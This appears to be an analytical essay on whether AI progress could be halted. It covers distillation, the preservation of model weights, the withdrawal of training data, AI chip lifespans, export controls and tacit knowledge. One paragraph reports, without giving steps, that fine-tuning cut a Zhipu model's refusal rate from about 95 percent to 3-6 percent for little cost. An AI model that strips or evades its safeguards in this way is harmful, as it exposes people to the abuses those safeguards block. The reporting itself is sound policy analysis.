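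Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes sceptical reactions online and notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded without permission. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it is no reason to doubt that the exchanges took place. A bigger gap in Anthropic's account is that the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits on its rivals, and it uses the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

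If each answer had about 1,000 tokens, the answers from 16 million exchanges would total roughly 16 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the text in Olmo 3's main training run. Answers in long programming tasks may be many times longer, but even ten times as much text would be only 3 percent. That is plenty for post-training, but far too little to replace the main stage of training. The laboratories still needed a capable model of their own and chips to train it further.

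Distillation also leaves out much of the original. The student learns mainly from the kinds of prompts its developer thought to send, so it may be much weaker elsewhere. Anthropic argues that it probably does not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Its developer also does not learn how the teacher was made. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggests the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. A laboratory that depends on a rival's newest model would have trouble keeping up if it lost access, but it would still have the answers it had saved and the model it had trained.

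Stopping distillation altogether would be difficult. The American agencies suggest that companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect, but this could also harm honest customers whose heavy use looks suspicious. Commentators in Lawfare doubt that the government's plans will deter Chinese laboratories. Companies cannot police distillation from open weights, because anyone who has the file can generate answers in private.

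### What an old copy is good for

An archivist can preserve model weights exactly and indefinitely by keeping several copies, checking them against a checksum and moving them to new drives, since a drive can fail within a few years. The main danger is that nobody bothers to do this. The few people who have an obscure or outdated model may delete it to free disk space, and they have less reason to keep it when a better one is free. A halt in AI development would remove that reason for discarding the strongest existing weights, because no better model would replace them.

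The information in a model's weights goes out of date. A model trained in 2026 would contain no information about a law passed in 2036, and it might write programs for obsolete versions of software. Users can partly solve this by putting current documents in the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. The model's general abilities, such as translating or solving equations, would change little.

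Running the model is harder because large models need suitable chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least thirteen of them, with little room left for the text the model is working on. In practice that means two standard servers of eight chips each. Storing each weight in half a byte would let the model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality. Mage-Flow needs only about 20 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer. As chips became scarce, people would lose the use of the largest models first, even if they still had the files.

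Someone with the weights and enough chips can use the model without permission. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose, and this can remove its safeguards. Bot Mutiny, citing the House investigation, reports that Zhipu's newest model originally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but testers reduced that rate to between 3 and 6 percent with an estimated $4,400 of computing.

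Having a model's weights spares a developer the cost of the original training, and Composer 2 shows that a company can turn someone else's model into a better specialist. But larger improvements take much more training, as the latest round for Apertus 1.5 showed. To build a much stronger successor, a developer with a copy of today's best weights would still need new data, a great many chips and people who know how to use them.

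## Does training data decay, and can it be withheld?

The data for a stronger successor could come from four kinds of source. Public web text is anything a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, can fetch without paying or logging in. Private collections, such as a newspaper's archive or a company's records of how people use its software, belong to someone who can charge for access. Human demonstrations and ratings come from people commissioned to write good answers for a model to imitate or to judge which of its own answers is better. Task environments, used for reinforcement learning, each combine a task, the software in which a model attempts it (such as a replica of a shopping website) and a program that scores the result.

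Web text supplies most of the main stage of training. Demonstrations, ratings and environments are far smaller and belong mainly to post-training.

### The web in storage

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has published free copies of part of the web since 2008. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The extracted text takes up about 6.4 terabytes compressed and would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The complete pages would need five 20-terabyte drives. Common Crawl keeps its archive on Amazon's servers and, as an experiment, has also put the April 2026 crawl on Hugging Face.

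The archive has large gaps. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, found that three months of crawls in 2026 recorded only 13 percent of registered German domains and 24 percent of Slovak ones, although 78 percent of a random sample of Slovak domains responded to Lawenda's own crawler.

Raw crawls are also full of navigation menus, advertisements and duplicates. In 2024 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned selection from 96 crawls. It had about 15 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Olmo 3's main training run used, and took up about 44 terabytes. Anyone may download it, which would take about four days over a gigabit connection, and nobody knows how many people have.

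### Sites that close and pages that vanish

Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may fetch. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced these files back to 2016 for 14,000 domains behind three open training sets. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the text in these sets came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, after OpenAI and Google had announced crawler names that owners could block, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it had risen from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and for news sites it was nearly 45 percent.

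Later counts depend heavily on which sites the researchers checked. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5 percent fully blocked Common Crawl's. Lawenda checked 3.4 million mostly ordinary sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that only 0.7 percent (Germany) to 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. These figures are slightly too low, because a list taken from Common Crawl tends to omit sites that block Common Crawl. In Slovakia, such a list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

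Site owners often had not chosen to opt out themselves. On the Czech list, 78 percent of the opt-outs came from default settings at web platforms and hosting companies. One company can therefore opt thousands of sites out, or back in, by changing a template.

A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. It has more force in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers to respect machine-readable opt-outs. Some companies also block crawlers technically. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for two organisations that campaign for open access to knowledge, say in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026) that the most valuable content is the most likely to be withheld. Popular sites restrict crawlers more than ordinary sites do, which is consistent with this claim.

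Web pages also disappear when nobody is trying to withhold them from AI companies. For a 2024 study, the Pew Research Center tested almost a million web addresses collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of all the addresses and 38 percent of those from 2013 no longer worked. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl's archive, so every dead page it counted had already been saved there.

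Closing a site has little effect on earlier copies, because Common Crawl applies an opt-out only when it crawls a site (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). Copies of C4, an April 2019 training set that Longpre and colleagues audited, still contain the pages that site owners have since put off limits.

Publishers have also tried to get old pages removed. Common Crawl explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. An investigation by The Atlantic, summarised by PPC Land, found articles still in the archives after publishers had asked for their removal. Common Crawl disputes the charge that it misled publishers, but its own account of the files also implies that the old copies remain.

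Publishers have since increased the pressure. In April 2026, 20 publishers including CNN and NBC opted out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June, another trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already had, according to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). Even if Common Crawl complied fully, FineWeb and everyone's private downloads would remain unchanged.

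Blocking web archives endangers pages that nobody has saved yet. More than 340 American local news sites now limit the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Major publishers had done so earlier because they feared AI companies would take training data from the archive. If a site deletes an article it published while blocking the archive, no public copy may remain. Older saved text is safe, but the record of the years after about 2023 may be less complete.

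### Does the missing text matter?

Fan and colleagues tested how much a model's performance suffers when sites bar AI crawlers. From FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, they removed every page whose site barred AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained two models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with the barred pages and one without. Across ten standard tests, the model trained with the barred pages averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained without them averaged 42.8 percent, so removing the pages made no visible difference. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6 percent.

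One reason is that other sites republish the same material. Before the filtering, 0.35 percent of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times page, and 0.27 percent still did afterwards. The models trained without the barred pages did worse on facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements, and a related experiment showed a loss of medical knowledge. Models this small can hold few specialised facts anyway, so a much larger one might lose more. But developers seem to lose very little general ability in their models when a newspaper withdraws its articles.

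Better selection of training text also matters. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it improved training efficiency at most threefold, but they considered the estimate too uncertain to include in their main total.

### Books3

Books3 is the best-documented case of a text collection being withdrawn. The programmer Shawn Presser published it in 2020, with the full text of about 197,000 books from a pirate library, and it became part of a popular open training set called The Pile. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, persuaded the main host to take Books3 down.

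By then it had been available for almost three years. Meta had used it to train its first Llama model, and according to a June 2025 court ruling, an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded it in early 2021. Copies kept circulating through file-sharing networks. Anthropic later reached a settlement with authors over two other pirate libraries. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its files from those libraries, but not the models it had already trained.

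The same ruling describes another way to replace a missing collection. Anthropic spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The judge held that this was lawful. Under this ruling, publishers can refuse to license their electronic files, but they can't stop a company from scanning paper copies it has bought.

### Data that never reaches the web

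Private collections, expert answers and task environments are easier to withhold because few people hold a copy. The seller delivers them to a customer under contract, and neither has a reason to post them online. They are also expensive. Recruiters advertise a rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, an American company that finds such experts for developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts.

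In China, a single record of how a person used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for around 10,000 yuan, according to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments. Much of the work of building them is ordinary programming. SemiAnalysis notes that teaching a model to operate a computer can involve rebuilding existing websites, and that laboratories outsource this because it is slow.

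Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in the answer, explains why a developer might pay so much. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. One round of training on that task costs $480, and five rounds cost $2,400. A badly designed task would waste that money, so it makes sense to spend a comparable sum on designing the task well. The exact figures are debatable, but poor data does waste compute.

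Mistakes in the scoring program are a problem. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test built like a task environment. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI examined 138 of the test's problems and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole test was presumably lower.

Environments also become less useful for training as models improve. Common reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt at a task with the average of a group of attempts. An attempt with score r is weighted by (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average and s is the spread of its scores. If every attempt succeeds, r always equals m and the model has nothing to learn from, so developers need harder tasks as their models improve. Ratings of an old model's mistakes also lose value once a new model no longer makes them. A halt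 would slow this kind of decay because models would stop improving, but the software in the environments would still need upkeep.

It is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from these data. In one clean comparison, published in January 2025, DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without human demonstrations. The share of problems it solved in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. SemiAnalysis likewise says that OpenAI's o1 improved most over GPT-4o, the model it was built from, in areas where a program can check the answer. But Epoch AI warns that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and gains in competition mathematics may not carry over to other work.

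Data owners do not always want to withhold what they have. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, some of which also supply environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win more Chinese developers as clients. The US government could forbid such sales, but it could not easily undo a leak like the one 虎嗅网 describes, in which Mercor lost four terabytes of data and Meta suspended its work with the company.

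### Data that models can make themselves

Synthetic data is training material produced by a model. A developer can get it from a stronger model, which is called distillation, or from its own model. The method is most reliable when a program can check the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program rejects the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model on the right ones. The check supplies information the model did not have, namely which attempts were correct.

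In 2024 Trieu Trinh and colleagues took this further with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. They trained it on 100 million computer-generated geometry examples and no human proofs, and it solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. DeepSeek's experiment also relied on checkable problems. Checked answers replaced the demonstrations, but the base model had still first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including web text. No program can settle which version of a legal brief or a eulogy is better, so developers rely on human judgement or another model's.

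Training repeatedly on unchecked output is riskier. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000. A sample of 10,000 sentences from a perfectly accurate model will miss it 37 percent of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024 by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, training the next on its output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the deterioration was minor.

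Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the same year what happens if each generation's output is added to the old data instead of replacing it. Their simplest case is linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy measurements. Let e be the error of the first model. With replacement, the error after n generations is n × e and grows without limit. With accumulation it is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

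which never reaches 1.65e, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. Small language models followed the same pattern in their experiments.

"Model collapse" is a danger for someone who has lost the original text. Developers who keep their old crawls can avoid it, though this does not make synthetic text as useful as new human writing. Crawls from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are particularly valuable because they contain very little machine-written text and nobody can go back and collect more.

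### Where data could run short

Anyone trying to repeat today's training could start with a single surviving copy of the FineWeb dataset, so finding web text would hardly delay them. The supply of text is more likely to limit how much training sets can grow. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if their training sets kept growing at the same pace. Synthetic data and repeated use of the same text could push that date back.

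Environments and expert data are the more likely bottleneck for a developer cut off from its suppliers, though the delay may be short for a large country. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese data companies are about six months to a year behind their American counterparts, and one of them, UniPat, was reportedly negotiating a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task, 10,000 tasks would cost $24 million, which a government could easily afford but a university department could not. The industry is so young (Mercor was founded in 2023) that it could probably replace most private environments within a few years if they all disappeared, provided that it could still hire the experts and had enough chips to test its tasks on capable models.

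## How long do AI chips last, and who can replace them?

Every AI chip eventually breaks, so a developer who has enough chips today will run short without replacements. A ban on manufacture would stop the supply of new chips, but the chips already in data centres would go on training and running models until they wore out.

That stock is large and mostly new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that some 16 million of these were running. The total has grown a great deal since. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, just over sixty very large sites, some still under construction, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44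 million in July 2026. (A new Nvidia chip counts as several H100s, so there are fewer physical chips.)

The supply of new AI chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, he found that the capacity sold each quarter by all makers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, delaying a ban by a year would leave more than twice as much capacity in place.

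### Faulty, dead and obsolete chips

A chip has a fault when it stops working properly, and restarting it often fixes it. A dead chip never works again. An obsolete chip still works, but its owner would rather use the electricity and floor space for a newer one. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, which is a strong reason to upgrade.

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of these chips at three to six years, though its *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact figure is controversial and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Such estimates partly reflect when owners choose to upgrade, and few owners would throw out a working chip if nobody could buy a newer one.

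The best-known figures on faults come from Meta, which trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* attributes 148 of these stops to the processors or the links between them, and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, a rate of about 9 percent a year.

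The real rate of permanent failure was probably lower. All but three of the interruptions needed little manual work, although that does not prove the chips recovered, since software can also move a job to a spare machine. Some chips kept working but slowed down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, explains that one slow chip can hold up thousands of others, so engineers had to find slow chips even when they seemed to be working normally. A chip like that might still be good enough to run a model that answers users' questions.

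Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 Nvidia chips in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, over 855 days. Many errors required staff to reset a chip or restart the machine, which took 23 hours in one case because other jobs had to finish first. The chips' memory has spare rows that can replace damaged ones, and staff replaced chips that repeatedly ran out of spares. Each machine was available 99.5 percent of the time. But the team counted errors, not dead chips, and Delta's H100s had only just entered service.

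Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a longer record. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 chip-years of operation from its 18,688 Nvidia chips. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same records, covers 19,319 chips, including some added later. Of these, 1,127 lost contact with the rest of the computer and 3,093 had a memory error too large for automatic correction. In about six years, 22 percent of the chips failed at least once, or roughly 4 percent a year.

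Titan's chips were much older than the H100, and their reliability varied from batch to batch. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) used only the older batch to avoid biased estimates. Heat also mattered, and chips in the top section of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom.

### How fast would the stock shrink?

Suppose factories stopped making AI chips and owners lost a fixed share r of the remaining ones each year. After t years, the surviving share would be

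(1 − r)ᵗ

and half would be gone after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − r) years. The table applies this to the 44 million H100-equivalents of mid-2026. The 9 percent rate treats every Llama 3 fault as a death, 4 percent is Titan's rate of first failures, and 3 percent assumes somewhat better luck or care.

| Lost each year | Half gone after | Share left after 20 years | H100-equivalents left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
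| 9% | 7 years | 15% | 6.7 million |
| 4% | 17 years | 44% | 19 million |
| 3% | 23 years | 54% | 24 million |

Even 6.7 million is about 400 times the capacity that Meta used for Llama 3. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took about 25,000 chips to train, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs of that size at once.

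Developers do not say how many chips their largest training runs use today. A generous guess is that one run uses all of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. The Huawei site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so Colossus 2 has around 1.2 million. If the world's stock shrank by 9 percent a year, it would still be five times that size after 20 years and would take 38 years to fall below 1.2 million.

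The calculation's weakest assumption is the fixed rate of loss. Electronics often fail more in their first months and again in old age, when solder cracks and metal corrodes. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so none has run for ten years. If the annual loss started at 3 percent and rose by one percentage point every year, only 7 percent of the stock would remain after 20 years, or 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That would still be enough for two sites like Colossus 2, but further losses would soon leave too few.

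A training run also needs its chips in one place, or at least with fast connections between them. This would be easier to arrange because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Cables and network switches break too, and they caused 35 of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. But other industries use similar parts, and a ban on AI chips would presumably let factories keep making them.

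Owners could also make the stock last longer by repairing faults outside the silicon. Titan's operators reworked the chips' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once. A technician can also replace a broken power supply or fan with one from a dead server. A failed processor or memory stack is much harder to fix, because the factory bonds both into a single package.

Running fewer chips at a time would make them last longer if most of the damage comes from heat and use. If a chip aged only while switched on, and its owner ran it one year in three, the half-life of 7 years at the highest loss rate would become 22. This is the best case, because corrosion continues in storage and repeated heating and cooling strains the solder. Companies would want most of their chips for paying customers, so somebody would have to pay or order them to leave chips idle.

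Spare machines let a large job continue when a machine drops out, though they don't slow the losses. Cui and colleagues simulated larger clusters and found that operators would need 5 to 20 percent more machines than the job required. If each machine were available 99.9 percent of the time, operators would need only a quarter as many spares.

### Where new chips come from

If the stock lasts for decades, a government that wants to keep AI chips from someone has to act before delivery. It can do so at several points in the supply chain.

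| Step | Main suppliers | Chinese substitutes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | Local tools for parts of the work |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Prototype only, production unlikely before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with half the transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, two generations behind |
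| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, relatively strong |

Engineers write code that describes what a chip should do. Design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that the layout will work. The US government restricted sales of this software to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction within weeks. A customer who lost access might keep using an old version, but the software needs new data from the factory, and often new features, for each new manufacturing process. It is unclear how long a complete Chinese replacement would take to develop.

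The factory then uses light to print the layout onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light can print very fine details because its wavelength is very short. ASML's machines produce it by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, then direct it onto the wafer with extremely smooth mirrors. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch AI expects China's own machines probably won't be ready until after 2030.

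SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, uses an older kind of lithography and prints a layer in several passes to get finer details. The extra passes make production slower and more expensive, and each one can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead for the rest of the decade.

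A new chip factory takes years to build and start up, even for a company that already knows how to run one. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Manufacturers make it by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically, which lets the processor read data fast enough to avoid sitting idle. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The Chinese memory maker CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month by 2028.

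Packaging joins the processor and the memory. Chinese firms have done this kind of work for foreign customers for decades, and they can still buy many of the most important packaging machines because American export controls do not explicitly cover them. Huawei plans to take advantage of this by stacking one processor on top of another, which would make up for some of SMIC's lower density. But it does not expect to do so in an AI chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

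### Knowing how to run a factory

A complete set of designs and machines would still not be enough to make chips at a reasonable cost. Specks of dust and tiny errors ruin some of the chips on every wafer, and the working share is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per unit of area, a chip of area A has a yield of

e^(−DA)

Defects therefore lower the yield of large chips most. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12 percent. If the factory stacked two of these AI chips without testing them first, fewer than 2 percent of the pairs would work. Huawei appears to have designed around this problem by using smaller pieces of silicon. Its best AI chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and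 its successor uses two of about 400.

The alternative is to reduce D, which takes practice. Engineers run wafers, trace the defects to a particular machine, chemical or setting, change something and run more wafers. Much of what they learn applies only to their own equipment, and companies keep the rest secret. So Huawei plans to use stacking in several generations of phone chips before it tries an AI chip. Phone chips are smaller and run cooler, and Huawei sells tens of millions of them, which will give its engineers plenty to learn from.

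TSMC's plant in Arizona had the company's full support but still needed people who had done the work before. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. Former ASML staff worked on the Chinese lithography project, which also suggests that drawings alone would not have been enough.

### Export controls and ways around them

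The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has changed the rules several times, and in December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

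China has found several ways around the controls. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million worth of advanced wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Chinese firms also bought some 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the ban on it took effect. Advance notice of the ban gave them time to build this stockpile, which softened the loss of supply for about two years. It supported much of Huawei's production in 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

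HBM smuggling continues, but its scale is hard to measure. Epoch AI tried to estimate it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. By this estimate, smuggled HBM would supply the memory for about 80,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

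Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no cap on how much computing a customer may rent remotely, even on Nvidia's newest chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a way to identify customers before it can tell how they are getting around its rules.

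Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output. Half of the chips use slower memory because there isn't enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other source of memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

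Software is another problem for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan reported that it had trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

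### A slower rival or a more independent one?

Supporters of the export controls can point to Epoch AI's conclusion that the controls have made progress far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei. Huawei's best chip in 2026 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

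Critics argue that the export controls created a market for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says the chip shortage leads Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently and the government to conclude that it must secure its own supply. Epoch AI describes a similar process for software. Laboratories that cannot get Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's and expose faults in its programming tools, which Huawei can then fix. By this reasoning, selling Nvidia chips to China would slow the development of a substitute, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

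Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it would have tried to replace foreign suppliers anyway. But the controls have surely helped Chinese chipmakers by guaranteeing them a domestic market. The two arguments also concern different periods. Until about 2030, China's loss of compute from the controls looks much larger than its gains from substitution. The evidence for the 2030s is much weaker. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times its output in 2026.

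A restraint meant to last for decades would have to keep working despite that growth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying on the concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and warns that the chain's bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait.

How well the controls work also depends on their aim. A Chinese laboratory competing with an American one is at a severe disadvantage if its main domestic supplier makes 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. But if the aim is to stop a country from training a powerful model at all, the relevant comparison is with the compute needed to train one. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is more than fifty times the capacity that Meta used to train Llama 3.

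## Would the skills fade if people stopped using them?

If a halt lasted until most of the world's AI chips had worn out, many of the people who know how to train models on them would have retired by then. Archivists could preserve papers, code and weights, but the tacit knowledge those people gained through practice might be lost. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons through a similar loss of tacit knowledge.

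### The argument for uninventing the bomb

Their argument has four steps:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as physics and blueprints.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge only through practice or from someone who has it.
3. If design and testing stop for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone with this knowledge will retire or die without passing it on.
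4. Anyone who then wanted the weapon would have to reinvent it, because surviving documents and warheads would not be enough to copy it.

In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that people can uninvent nuclear weapons to the extent that the weapons depend on highly specific tacit knowledge. They did not expect physics textbooks to vanish or reinvention to be impossible, but they hoped that reinvention would be slow and laborious enough for intelligence agencies to notice it in time.

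For the first step, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. The weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but had to keep adjusting them to match real explosions. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the bomb's actual yield. Deciding which parts of a simulation to trust took judgment, which they learned by working with senior designers. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and could not. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

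Some of these designers had a reason to stress their own judgment, since they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not dispute that judgment was important. A more serious limitation is that most of the designers had worked on compact, highly tuned warheads, in which a small error can ruin the main explosion, while a larger and cruder bomb tolerates more error.

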